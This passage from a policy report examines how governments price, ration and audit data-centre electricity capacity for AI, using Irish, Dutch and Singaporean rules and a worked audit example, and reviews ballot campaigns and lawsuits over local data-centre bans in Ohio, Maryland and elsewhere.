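Most current price-based rules aim more narrowly to make data centres cover the costs they cause. Texas's SB 6 requires customers of 75 MW or more to pay transmission fees and upfront costs. Ohio charges new data centres between $10,000 and $100,000 to study their grid connection. AI Now recommends that every state put customers above 20 MW in a separate rate class and charge that class the full cost of serving it.

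The White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026 has the same aim. Large technology companies promised to pay for the new power supply and grid upgrades that their data centres need. The pledge is voluntary and, like the tariffs, does not limit total electricity use. If companies keep it, households may be better protected from higher bills, but a company can still connect as much data centre capacity as it is willing to pay for.

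A tax could reduce demand more directly. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) discuss a proposal to charge data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a site that uses half its connection capacity on average, this comes to about $228,000 a year per megawatt of capacity. That is more than twice the highest bid in the example, so none of the five companies would build. Bornstein and Bedi prefer tradable permits, objecting that the tax would fall equally on sites that use clean power and would encourage companies to leave.

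### Why companies compute less in the permit model

Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap on inference to cut emissions and help universities and small companies compete with the largest developers. They limit the cap to inference because they think capping all computing would damage research. A public body would give free annual allowances, measured in units of power, to every company whose computation exceeds a certain level. Companies could use, sell or save these allowances.

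In the model, a company decides how many operations, x, to perform in a year. More operations improve its AI's performance, but by less and less. The remaining error is x^(−k), where k is a positive number. Each operation also costs a fixed amount, a, for electricity, cooling and equipment. The company minimises the sum of its error and its costs, which gives:

x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

Under the permit system, a company can sell the allowance for any operation it doesn't perform, at a price b. Each operation it does perform now costs a to run, plus b because the company has to buy the allowance or give up the chance to sell it. The best choice becomes:

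x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

The company performs fewer operations whenever permits have a positive price, because a + b is then larger than a. If k is 1, computing falls by 29% when a permit costs as much as running the operation, and by half when it costs three times as much.

The company's allowance does not appear in the second formula. The whole reduction comes from the permit price, which Bornstein and Bedi assume rather than derive from the number of permits. In a real market, if the public body issued more permits than companies wanted to use, the price would fall to zero and companies would compute as much as before. The model therefore supports the point that companies use less of something when it costs more, but it does not estimate how far a particular cap would reduce computing.

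Their method of giving out allowances could easily produce such a surplus. Each company's allowance equals its current number of operations multiplied by a benchmark for power per operation and an adjustment factor that officials can set. With the factor at one, a company that exactly meets the benchmark gets enough to continue as it is. If it doubles its operations, its later allowances double too, unless officials tighten the benchmark. The total can grow with the industry, so it isn't a fixed budget. Companies would also have a reason to compute more now to receive more later. The model omits this incentive because it treats the allowance as fixed.

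Bornstein and Bedi accept these free, output-based allowances because they fear that companies would otherwise move away. But the model does not let companies relocate, and it covers a single year, so nobody can save permits for later years. It also leaves out competition, which may lead a company to keep computing at a loss to avoid falling behind a rival.

They find that a company with a large enough allowance is better off than it would be without the system. That can't be true of every company, because every permit sold has a buyer. A state could keep the trading and avoid most of these problems by fixing the number of permits first and then auctioning them, as in the 500 MW example.

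### Governments that already ration power

#### The Netherlands

The Dutch government restricts data centres above a national size threshold. In February 2022, during a dispute over a large data centre that Meta planned in the town of Zeewolde, it temporarily stopped municipalities from approving sites that both cover more than 10 hectares and have a connection of at least 70 MW. It later made the restriction a lasting part of national planning rules, with exceptions for Eemshaven and Middenmeer, two areas in the north that already hosted very large data centres.

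The restriction applies only to sites that meet both conditions, so a 100 MW data centre on nine hectares would be exempt. The rule controls where the largest buildings go, and their location was the main complaint in Zeewolde.

#### Ireland

Data centres' share of Ireland's electricity use rose from 5% in 2015 to 21% in 2023, and they accounted for 85% of the growth in demand, according to the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU). In November 2021 the CRU told grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. It rejected a moratorium, but *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, by the law firm William Fry, describes the effect as a de facto moratorium.

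New rules followed on 12 December 2025. They measure connections in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which are roughly equal to megawatts. Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes three sizes:

- Data centres below 1 MVA are exempt from the new requirements.
- Those from 1 MVA to just under 10 MVA need on-site generation that can cover their full connection.
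- Those of 10 MVA or more need generation or storage of at least the same size as their connection, on site or electrically close to it, and have to offer it to the electricity market.

Every data centre of 1 MVA or more must also match at least 80% of its annual electricity use with additional renewable electricity generated in Ireland, within six years of its connection. Grid operators consider whether the local network is already strained, which matters because 97% of Ireland's data centres are in Dublin, according to Matheson. They can reduce the connection of an owner who breaks the rules. Applications from before 12 December 2025 stay under the old policy.

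Ireland has in effect replaced a shortage of grid connections with a requirement that data centre developers build power plants to connect. Like an auction, this favours companies with money, but the public gets generating capacity instead of revenue. It also lets data centres' total electricity use keep growing. In projections presented to a parliamentary committee in September, data centres were projected to account for about 35% of electricity demand by 2035, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026).

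The rule has moved some of the strain to the gas network. The regulator found that 17 planned data centres would need as much gas as 2.6 million homes, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026). Ireland plans to offer data centres cheaper gas if they accept that their supply may be interrupted.

The policy is now before the High Court. In November 2026 the regulator's lawyers denied that it had breached climate law and argued that its main role was to protect security of supply, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026).

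#### Singapore

Singapore paused data-centre growth in 2019 because data centres use so much land, water and energy, according to its Economic Development Board. Singapore lifted the pause in 2022 and began to award capacity by competition. Meanwhile, developers built heavily in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia.

The pilot round awarded about 80 MW in July 2023. The four winners, chosen from more than 20 proposals, were Equinix, GDS, Microsoft and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Pilot Data Centre* (2023). In May 2024 the government announced an allowance of at least 300 MW over the next few years, plus another 200 MW reserved for operators that use green energy. EDB's *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one third* put existing capacity at 1.4 GW.

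This allowance resembles an infrastructure budget, since it sets a quantity and reserves part of it for a favoured type of project. But the words "at least" make the number a minimum, and the government can add to it without a vote.

A second round opened in December 2025. EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) required applicants to explain how they would strengthen Singapore as a technology hub, how much they would invest, and what they would do for research and training. They also had to get at least 50% of their power from approved green sources, such as biomethane or low-carbon hydrogen, and keep the overhead factor for cooling and electrical losses at or below 1.25 at full load.

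In August 2026 the government provisionally awarded 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres, again from more than 20 proposals. All four will build on Jurong Island. The government will consider whether to hold another round in 18 to 24 months, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026). The two rounds released about 280 MW in the seven years after the pause began, or about 40 MW a year. Companies with exceptional proposals can also apply through a separate scheme, so the competitions do not cap all new capacity.

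Officials judged the proposals "holistically", and the fact sheet for the second round assigns no weights to the criteria. Officials can therefore recognise an unusual project, but losing applicants and citizens can't easily check the decision. The criteria also favour companies that bring AI computing to Singapore. Rationing there could slow overall data centre growth while giving AI a larger share of what gets built.

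On 7 October 2026, Singapore's Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill. The law lets the government turn the economic and environmental promises that companies made to win capacity into conditions of their licences, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (MDDI, 2026). Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, reports that fines could reach S$1 million or 10% of a company's turnover in Singapore.

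## Auditing what the capacity is used for

If a state awards a company 100 MW for medical research, auditors can read the site's electricity use from the utility's meter, but the meter doesn't show whether the computers are doing that research. Auditors would need records that only the operator and its customers hold to check this. Neither the European Union's reporting scheme nor the main proposal in Congress covers those records.

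### What exists, what is running and what it does

An auditor has to find out how much capacity a site has, how much of it was used and what it was used for, in that order. The installed equipment limits how much could have been used, and the amount used determines how much work the operator has to account for.

| Question | Records that outsiders hold | Records that only the operator or its customers hold |
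|---|---|---|
| How much capacity exists? | Building permits, size of the grid connection, chip suppliers' sales records | Equipment inventory, cooling design |
| How much is running? | Utility meter, water bills, fuel deliveries | Separate meters for the computers and the cooling |
| What is it running? | Volume of data traffic, from network providers | Job logs, customer contracts, training records |

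The software that schedules work on a cluster keeps a job log, which lists each task, the account that submitted it, the chips it used and when it ran.

Data centres can use much less grid capacity than they have reserved. Dutch data centres use only around a third of theirs, according to research cited in SOMO's *EU's data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*. SOMO, which investigates multinational companies, takes this as a reason to doubt that Europe is short of data centres. The Dutch sites could also roughly triple their electricity use without any new connection, so a state that counted only new awards of capacity could miss a lot of growth.

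The third question is especially hard to answer in a colocation data centre, where tenants install their own servers and the landlord supplies space, power and cooling. The landlord usually has no job logs, so an auditor would have to get them from each tenant.

### What the European Union collects

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment. Operators report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year. They have to supply:

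- **Identity:** the site's name, owner, operator, municipality, type and opening date, and how much backup its power and cooling systems have.
- **Energy:** the power rating of the computing equipment, total energy use, energy use by the computers alone, backup generation, services to the grid, and renewable energy by source.
- **Building and cooling:** floor area, total water and drinking water, reused waste heat and its temperature, the air temperature setting, refrigerants and the local need for cooling.
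- **Equipment:** a performance rating for the servers, and total data storage.
- **Traffic:** network bandwidth and the amount of data entering and leaving.

These fields work well for answering the second question. An auditor can divide total energy by the computers' energy to get the overhead factor, and so tell whether energy use rose because of a hot summer or a busier cluster. Operators must also keep records of their measuring points and devices for at least ten years.

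The fields are less useful for estimating AI capacity. The server rating comes from a standard performance test, and Uptime Institute (2025), which advises and certifies data centres, wants operators to state separately how they measure ordinary processors and GPUs. Without that, a regulator can't tell what a single capacity figure means. No field covers which models the site trained or ran, or for whom.

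Only 36% of eligible data centres, around 770, had reported by April 2026, according to Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*. The Commission considered 80% of the data submitted reliable. Participation was also 36% in the first reporting round, when about one in six Irish sites and none in Czechia reported, according to Green Web Foundation's *What we’ve learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe*. The foundation, which campaigns for an internet free of fossil fuels, knew of no consequences for failing to report.

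Even the 36% figure is uncertain because no EU country could say exactly how many data centres it has, according to the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'*. Most governments would therefore have to start an audit by counting their data centres.

Colocation makes auditing harder because operators have to get the data from their tenants. Uptime Institute calls the duty to collect server and traffic data from tenants "unworkable". It says Equinix told its tenants to report a measure of efficiency instead of the capacity figure the regulation requires. Another operator considered sending its tenants a general letter and hoping that nobody would answer. Uptime's clients include the companies that have to file these reports, but the examples are specific enough to take seriously. A state that wanted job logs from tenants would face the same difficulty,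 but could reduce it by requiring each large tenant to report directly.

The published results concern efficiency and energy sources. Average overhead differs by about 40% between the smallest and largest sites, and larger sites tend to use more water for each unit of computing energy. Renewables supplied 87% of the energy (International Institute of Refrigeration, *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*). But the Green Web Foundation notes that about 70% of the renewable total is backed by guarantees of origin, certificates that a wind or solar farm can sell separately from its electricity. A state that accepted certificates of "medical computing" could similarly end up with paperwork that gives little information about the machines on the site.

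### What S. 4214 would collect

Under S. 4214, the U.S. Senate bill that would halt AI data-centre construction, the Secretary of Energy would report to Congress every quarter on each AI data centre and publish the reports online. They would have to cover at least 11 subjects:

- **Money and contracts:** the financial vehicles behind the site's operation, its agreements on land, utilities and dealings with government, and a certification that it has used no public subsidies.
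- **Energy and environment:** energy use and infrastructure needs, water use, greenhouse gas emissions with air monitoring at the site boundary, wastewater and heat, cooling chemicals, and noise.
- **Work:** wages and benefits, and the number of temporary and permanent jobs.

None of these requires disclosure of the number of chips, the operations they performed, the models trained or the names of customers, even though the bill's findings are mostly about the dangers of AI. A neighbour could look up the site's noise level and staff pay, but not whether it had just trained a new model.

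The bill also lets the Secretary investigate through subpoenas, written questions and inspections, and make future permits depend on compliance. These powers cover information about the halt as well as the reports. Officials could reasonably demand job logs from a 15 MW site to find out whether it ran AI at scale and was therefore subject to the halt. The owner of a 100 MW liquid-cooled site, which the halt would cover because of its hardware, could argue that the logs were irrelevant.

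A future Congress could fix this by adding fields for the number and type of chips, total chip-hours, the largest single job, and the share of work that went to training. The bill also sets no fine for a late or false report, although knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime.

### Checking a declared use

Suppose one operator declares that its site will do medical research, and another that its site will only run models, not train them. An auditor could check these declarations in several ways, some of which are much closer to practical use than others.

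#### Declarations and logs

Before connecting, each operator could state the site's purpose, main customers, chips, expected electricity use and largest planned job. This declaration gives the auditor specific claims to test and makes false statements punishable, though it proves nothing by itself.

Utilities already use declarations for one kind of computing. Hydro-Québec, Québec's public utility, has a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining by businesses that devote at least 50 kW of capacity to it. A customer who requests a connection for another purpose faces different connection costs if the utility discovers mining within five years. But mining is a single, distinctive activity, while the same GPUs can screen drug molecules and train a chatbot on the same day.

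To test the medical declaration, an auditor could pick jobs from the log at random and ask for the matching grant, hospital contract or ethics approval. The sampling has to go by chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. A sample of jobs could easily miss a single enormous training run among thousands of small tasks. If a fraction f of the chip-hours is falsely labelled, the chance that a random sample of n hours includes at least one of them is:

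1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the hours are mislabelled, a random sample of 60 hours has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The sample has to be about 300 hours to have the same chance if only 1% are mislabelled. The auditor still has to recognise the false label, which may mean interviewing the researchers or looking at the code.

Al Ramiah and colleagues treat reviews of compute logs as equivalent to tax audits, done afterwards to find what earlier rules failed to prevent. Scheduling software already produces the logs, so auditors can use this method now if the award gives the state a right to see them and sets how long operators must keep them. A log, like a tax return, can be incomplete, so the auditor has to compare it with a record that someone else holds.

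Checking a declaration that a site only runs existing models requires a different test. Training a large model typically occupies thousands of chips on one job for weeks. Serving customers produces many short jobs, traffic that follows the working day, and a steady flow of data in and out. The traffic fields in the EU's data centre reporting could give a first hint of which kind of work a site does.

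The distinction between training a model and running one is becoming less clear. Some training methods have a model generate huge numbers of answers and then learn from the best of them, so much of the work looks like serving customers. A company could also use an existing model to write the code for its next one. It could truthfully declare this as running a model, but voters who wanted to slow AI might feel misled. A declaration should therefore cover who the work is for as well as the type of computation.

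#### Auditors and inspectors

Barnett and colleagues rated the technological readiness of many such methods in July 2025. A "high" rating means no technological hurdle remains, "medium" means real-world use needs significant effort, and "low" means the method has no working prototype or important parts of it are still undefined.

Auditors placed inside AI companies, modelled on compliance monitors in finance, get a medium rating. Automated auditors, which are AI systems that would monitor AI development while keeping its details private, get a low rating. Protected channels for whistleblowers get a high rating, and may be particularly valuable for the third question, because engineers know what their cluster is training and can report a job that never appeared in any log.

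On-site inspection and continuous monitoring of a data centre also rate highly. But the periodic inspections described in the paper verify chip inventories, which answers the first question but not the third. Servers look much the same whatever they are computing, so an inspector also needs access to the logs and the people who run the jobs.

#### Hardware that reports its own activity

A chip could in principle count its operations, sign the total with a secret key so that the owner couldn't alter it, and send it to a regulator. The regulator would then have a record of total computation that didn't depend on the operator's honesty.

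This is the least mature method. Barnett and colleagues rate the maturity of monitoring through such hardware as low, and Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that mechanisms requiring changes to the chips are not ready to deploy. A working design would also take years to spread as owners replaced their servers. A count of operations could show that a site had performed 10^26 of them, but it doesn't reveal their purpose, so the auditor would still need the logs to tell a protein study from a chatbot.

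In 2026, a state could rely on declarations, meters, chip counts and log sampling, and could add independent auditors after some preparation. It could not enforce a law that depended on chips reporting their own use.

### One audit of a 100 MW award

Company B won 100 MW in the example state's auction. Suppose the terms of the award required a declaration, and B said that it would run existing models for customers, do no training and draw 60 MW on average. Its expected electricity use is:

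60 MW × 8,760 hours = 525,600 MWh a year

The state accepts a difference of up to 5% in either direction. Between 5% and 10%, B has to explain the difference in writing. Above 10%, inspectors visit.

At the end of the year, the utility's meter shows 604,440 MWh, which is 78,840 MWh (15%) too much. B never drew more than 100 MW, so it stayed within its peak limit, but the difference is large enough for an inspection.

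The inspectors first check whether a heatwave increased the electricity used for cooling. At an overhead factor of 1.2, B's computers should have used 438,000 MWh. If a heatwave had caused the excess, the computers' own meters would show about that amount. They show 503,700 MWh, which is also 15% too much, so the computers did more work than B declared.

Next the inspectors count the chips. They find 50,000 Blackwell chips, the number B declared. At 1.67 kW each, the computers' electricity is enough for 302 million chip-hours. B's job logs contain 263 million, so 39 million are missing. (This assumes that idle chips draw no power. A real auditor would measure the idle draw and subtract it.)

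At 40% of full speed, the missing hours are enough for 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about seven times the estimated training compute of GPT-4 and more than the threshold in California's frontier AI law. The missing hours may have an innocent explanation, such as a faulty meter or a week of unlogged hardware tests, and B should have the chance to give it. If B has none, the inspectors can search its storage and staff records for signs of a training run.

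The 5% margin for error that the state allows is normal for electricity, but at a site this big it is worth about 13 million chip-hours, or 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train GPT-4. An operator could therefore train a substantial AI model without exceeding the margin. Meters can reveal extra work that is missing from the logs, but the reading wouldn't change if an operator replaced customers' work with training, hour for hour. Auditors would need to sample the work to find that the logs described it falsely.

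#### The penalty

Suppose the state fines B $200 for each excess MWh, two and a half times the cost of the electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total fine is $15.8 million. But if each chip rents for $3 an hour, the undeclared work was worth $118 million, so B would be willing to exceed its limit and pay the fine again next year.

To deter B, the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to exceed the gain. If the state catches half of all violations, it needs a fine of more than $236 million. A fine based on electricity prices will nearly always be too low, because electricity costs a small fraction of what AI computing is worth.

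The state could take back capacity instead. If it cuts B's permitted electricity for the next year by twice the excess, B's average draw falls from 60 MW to 42 MW and B loses 79 million chip-hours. This penalty remains effective when the price of computing changes. It is also harder for a rich company to treat as a cost of doing business, although it hurts customers who did nothing wrong.

### Enforcement before and after a violation

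Al Ramiah and colleagues compare two kinds of enforcement to two ways of collecting tax. Employers withhold payroll tax before workers receive their wages, and the tax office collects back taxes when it finds an underpayment. Fines on AI companies are like back taxes and may arrive years after a model is finished. If a state relied only on fines, companies could complete the training runs it meant to prevent and pay for them afterward.

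A deposit works more like withholding. The state could hold $100 million from B and return it in stages as B passes its audits. It could also start every new site on interruptible supply, which the utility can reduce at short notice, and grant a firm connection after two clean audits. An honest operator would have somewhat less reliable power for two years, which is a real drawback if it serves customers around the clock.

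The strongest tool is a clause in the connection agreement that lets the state reduce the site's electricity supply. If B refuses to let inspectors in, the state can order the utility to limit the site to, say, 20 MW until B admits them. This works within hours and doesn't depend on seizing B's money. It can also interrupt a training run in progress, which matters to people worried about dangerous AI.

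Cutting a site's power may also shut down a hospital's records or a bank's payments. Operators should therefore classify their work in advance as interruptible or essential. Training is usually interruptible because it can resume later from a saved copy, unlike a live medical service. The classification helps the auditor too, since an operator that asks the state to protect 80 MW as essential has to explain what is running on it. A curtailment order has to cover on-site generators as well as grid power.

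For repeated violations, the state can withdraw the award and auction the megawatts again. It should probably try lesser penalties first, since losing the whole connection leaves billions of dollars of equipment idle and the site's owner will fight the decision in court. These penalties work only if officials use them. The low response rate in Europe suggests that many companies will ignore a reporting duty when they expect no penalty.

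### Trade secrets, security and the public's right to know

Article 5 of the EU regulation requires governments to keep each data centre's figures confidential. The public sees totals and averages for each country and for the EU as a whole. The largest size category covers everything above 10 MW, so a 12 MW site and a 1,000 MW site fall into the same category.

Schmidt and Joyner traced the clause to January 2024, when Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed identical wording. The final text copied it almost word for word. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal, and the first draft already limited publication to aggregated data. The companies' wording added protection against freedom-of-information requests for data on individual sites.

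Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could break EU transparency rules, particularly those under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. Members of the European Parliament have called it "unlawful", according to Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*. Reporters for Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) requested the site data in all 27 member states and say they met "a wall of silence". The newsroom has since taken the matter to the committee that reviews compliance with the convention.

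On 21 September 2026 the Commission proposed sustainability labels for individual data centres. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to scrutinise the rules, and the first labels are due in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Lighthouse Reports objects in *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) that the labels give efficiency ratios instead of the real figures for water, heat and strain on the grid. This matters for a public budget because an efficient site can still use a lot of electricity, and voters who have capped megawatts need to know how many are being used.

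Companies have a reasonable case for some secrecy. A rival could estimate when B's next model would be ready from its monthly electricity use and chip purchases, and job logs might reveal unreleased products or a hospital's research. These are reasons not to publish the data, but regulators can still see it. Dutch operators that withhold figures from the public as trade secrets must still give them to the government, according to Green Web Foundation's *An EED update*. Kristina Irion, a specialist in information law at the University of Amsterdam, told Schmidt and Joyner that officials should judge confidentiality claims case by case. A company would then have to show how a particular figure could hurt it.

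Another reason for secrecy, sources close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner, is that operators might stop reporting if the public could see each site's data. But nearly two-thirds of operators don't report even with a guarantee of confidentiality. Participation might have been lower without that guarantee, but a state that can withhold electricity would get more data by making power conditional on reporting.

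Details of a site's backup power, cooling layout and guards can stay confidential, because they could help someone plan an attack and the public doesn't need them to check a budget. Publishing annual electricity and water totals is much less risky, especially for buildings anyone can find on a satellite map. Auditors could read the logs in a secure room on the site, seeing each job's length, chip count and type of customer, but not its data or code. They would examine a job in full only if it failed a check.

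The state could then publish the size of each award, the site's declared use, its annual electricity consumption and the result of its audit. Voters would have to trust the auditor on the rest, so it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that depends on B for next year's contract has a reason not to search thoroughly for 39 million missing chip-hours. The state could remove that reason by assigning auditors itself and funding them with a per-megawatt fee on every award holder.

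## Getting a vote held and making it stand in court

Campaigners for limits on data centres lost only three local votes in 2026, but at least six of their petitions never reached a ballot. Some had too few signatures, and others concerned matters that state or local law doesn't let voters decide. Courts can also overturn measures that pass. The most important test so far is a developer's lawsuit against a ban in Trenton, Ohio, in which no ruling had been reported by early December.

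### Reaching the ballot

Ohio's proposed constitutional amendment to ban large data centers needed 413,487 signatures, or 10% of the votes cast in the last race for governor. The signatures had to come from at least 44 of the state's 88 counties, according to Beecher Local's *Signature process begins to ban large data centers in Ohio* (2026). Campaigners had about 90 days, so they needed around 4,600 valid signatures a day. Henry's *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers* reports that they fell nearly 343,000 short, so they had only about 17% of what they needed. They are now aiming for the 2027 ballot.

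A city petition can need far fewer signatures. The Ohio constitution requires signatures from 10% of a city's "electors" to put a charter amendment to a vote. Trenton's council counted all 8,197 registered voters and demanded 820 signatures. The petition's sponsors counted only the 1,277 people who had voted in the last city election, so they needed 128 signatures, and they had 336 valid ones. In September the state Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the sponsors. According to Court News Ohio, the court had settled how to count electors in 1996, and a city charter can't override the state constitution.

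Even a group that knows how many valid signatures it needs has to collect extra, because some may be rejected. Trenton's campaigners collected more than 450 signatures, and about a quarter did not count. At that rate, a group that needs 820 would need to collect about 1,100.

Errors in the paperwork can invalidate every signature on a petition. In Marana, Arizona, about 2,800 people signed a petition against a rezoning for a 600-acre data-centre campus. The town clerk rejected it because the sheets lacked the legal descriptions of the properties, according to Ballotpedia. The sponsors then tried to withdraw the petition, but the clerk refused. By April, another citizens' group had sued over the rejection, and a property company had sued over the refused withdrawal.

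#### Frederick County

In January 2026 the council of Frederick County, Maryland, adopted an ordinance that mapped where data centres could be built. Opponents filed 24,053 signatures for a referendum. Officials accepted 21,029, above the 15,611 required, and certified the question for November. Landowners and data-centre companies sued, and a judge blocked the vote for two reasons.

One was that the ordinance was not the kind of "law" that the county charter lets voters overturn. The charter lists four exceptions to the right of referendum, including taxes but not zoning. But the Circuit Court for Frederick County's *Petition of Quantum Maryland, LLC, et al* (2026) found the wording ambiguous and turned to a recording of a 2011 meeting of the charter's drafters. They had wanted to keep zoning out of referendums, but left it off the list so that the public wouldn't think the land-use rules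 were changing.

The judge also called the petition's omission of the ordinance's coloured maps "fatal," according to The Daily Record's *Frederick County data center referendum case goes to MD Supreme Court* (2026). The county's election director had approved the petition's form in January, before volunteers collected the signatures. But she had warned that her approval did not settle whether the ordinance was open to referendum, and that the county attorney thought it was not.

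The Supreme Court of Maryland upheld the decision on 30 June, the day before the deadline for ballot wording. Its order, *In the Matter of Frederick County Data Center Referendum Committee* (2026), left the reasons for a later opinion. The petition may still have had some influence. The county executive announced a freeze on data-centre development the day after the order, according to Baltimore Fishbowl.

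#### What voters may decide

Many states let voters overturn legislative acts, such as passing a zoning law, but not administrative ones, such as applying that law to one builder. The village of Ashville, Ohio, used this distinction to resist a referendum on its agreement with the developer EdgeConneX. It also relied on an emergency clause, since Ohio exempts emergency measures from referendums. Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections* (2026) reports that the state Supreme Court rejected the emergency claim because the village had mostly repeated the statute's wording without explaining why waiting the usual 30 days would unnecessarily delay the project.

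The court did not decide whether the agreement was administrative. The county elections board then voted unanimously to allow the referendum, according to WYSU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (2026), and voters rejected the agreement in November. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled against campaigners in March, finding that the city's tax-incentive ordinance for a data centre was not open to referendum.

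A council can also avoid a vote by repealing the law that petitioners object to. In Mason, Michigan, 700 people signed a petition against data-centre regulations that its supporters thought inadequate. The council repealed the regulations by four votes to two, which left the petitioners no say over what replaced them. The mayor pointed out that the council could pass the regulations again at its next meeting, whereas waiting for the referendum would have suspended them for five months.

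In Wilmington, Ohio, a whole set of proposed data-centre regulations was kept off the ballot because one clause would have let private citizens sue data centres for zoning violations (Court News Ohio, *Proposed Data Center Regulations for Wilmington Will Not Be on November Ballot*, 2026). Six of the seven justices wrote that the city had no power to create such a right (Martinez-Smiley, *Wilmington data center ordinance can't be added to November ballot*, 2026).

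### Trenton after the vote

Trenton, a city of about 15,000 people near Cincinnati, changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centres in an industrial district. It also agreed to sell land to Prologis, a property developer preparing a 140-acre site there for Amazon Web Services, according to WYSU's *Backdoor deal or business as usual?* (2026). The city issued a zoning certificate for the project on 16 December 2025. In July 2026, days after residents filed their petition for a ban, the city approved a 15-year, 75% property tax cut for each new building, according to WYSU's *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center* (2026).

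On 3 November about 80% of voters approved the charter amendment, which bans building data centres that draw more than 25 MW. The Prologis project would draw 250 MW. On 9 November lawyers for residents demanded that the city revoke the project's zoning certificate, and on 12 November Prologis sued the city in federal court.

According to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026), Prologis argues that the amendment is unconstitutional and can't apply to its "vested, permitted and substantially constructed project." The company says that it has spent more than $42 million relying on valid city approvals, and that Ohio law protects developers who do so.

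The company's permits are probably stronger evidence than its spending. At the $10 million per megawatt quoted for the Janesville campus, a 250 MW data centre would cost $2.5 billion, so $42 million is less than 2% of the likely total. The $42 million is still a large sum to lose, and a court could find it substantial without finding that the project is nearly built.

The residents' demand also goes further than what the petition's sponsor, Barry Blankenship, promised. He said in July that the amendment would not stop the data centre already under construction but could prevent others, according to WYSU's *Trenton residents seek to put data center ban on November ballot* (2026). Prologis could cite his statement as evidence that voters never meant to cancel its project. But a court would normally give more weight to the amendment's text, and would have to decide whether a ban on "construction"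 covers finishing a building a developer has already started.

The city said it would defend the lawsuit but did not immediately act on the demand to revoke the certificate. Work on the site continued after Prologis sued, according to *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (Knobel, 2026).

On 19 November residents asked to join the case. *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge* (Nissley, 2026) reports that their lawyers argued the city and Prologis "share a common goal" although they are opposing parties in the case. The city had changed its zoning for data centres, cut the project's taxes and tried to keep the ban off the ballot. Without the residents, nobody in the case would argue for the voters if the city defended the ban weakly or settled.

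The latest ruling in the dispute is the state Supreme Court's September order, which decided only that the public could vote. If Prologis wins an exemption for its project, the ban will still apply to later ones. A ruling that the amendment itself is unconstitutional would be much more serious, because other Ohio cities adopted the same 25 MW limit.

### The developers' legal arguments

No court is reported to have struck down a data-centre limit that voters approved. Developers have had more success arguing that a local body lacked the power to act, although their clearest win came without a judgment.

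#### Lack of power and state override

Hill County was the first county in Texas to impose a one-year ban on new data centres. A developer sued, arguing that the county had no authority to impose it, and the county rescinded the ban within a week, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. Texas counties have only the powers that state law gives them. Many cities have broader "home rule" powers, but a state can usually override them.

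A state could therefore pass a law that cancels local bans. In Reason, a libertarian magazine, Christian Britschgi argues this is unlikely. States have overridden local zoning to get more homes built, but governors who once welcomed data centres are now restricting them too. He thinks developers have a better chance in Washington, where President Trump and some members of Congress see data centres as part of a race with other countries.

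#### Vested rights

A vested right protects a project from later rule changes, but states differ on when that protection starts. Many require a valid permit and substantial work or spending in good faith, and money a developer spends after learning that a ban is coming may count for less. In other states, protection starts when the developer submits a complete application.

The developer K-Nova argues in its lawsuit against Commercial Point, Ohio, that its rights became fixed on the day it applied, weeks before the village adopted an 18-month moratorium, according to Scioto Post. The company also says that its land may be used only for data centres, so the moratorium leaves it with expensive plots that it can't develop.

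Officials in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, applied a similar principle without a lawsuit. Giella reports that in November the planning commission unanimously approved a data centre under the old zoning rules because the developers had applied before the city adopted stricter ones in October. Vested rights are probably developers' best argument against a ban on a project already under way, but they are little help to a developer who hasn't yet applied.

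#### Contracts, and the test of Initiative 394

The US Constitution bars states, and therefore their cities, from passing laws that impair contracts. Courts ask whether a law seriously impairs an existing contract and, if so, whether it serves an important public purpose by reasonable means. They look more closely when the contract is the government's own.

Washington State tested this rule with a public vote on energy. By 1981 the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities, was building five nuclear plants, and their estimated cost had risen from about $4 billion to $24 billion. That November about 58% of voters approved Initiative 394, which required a public vote before public agencies could issue bonds for large energy projects, including plants already under construction.

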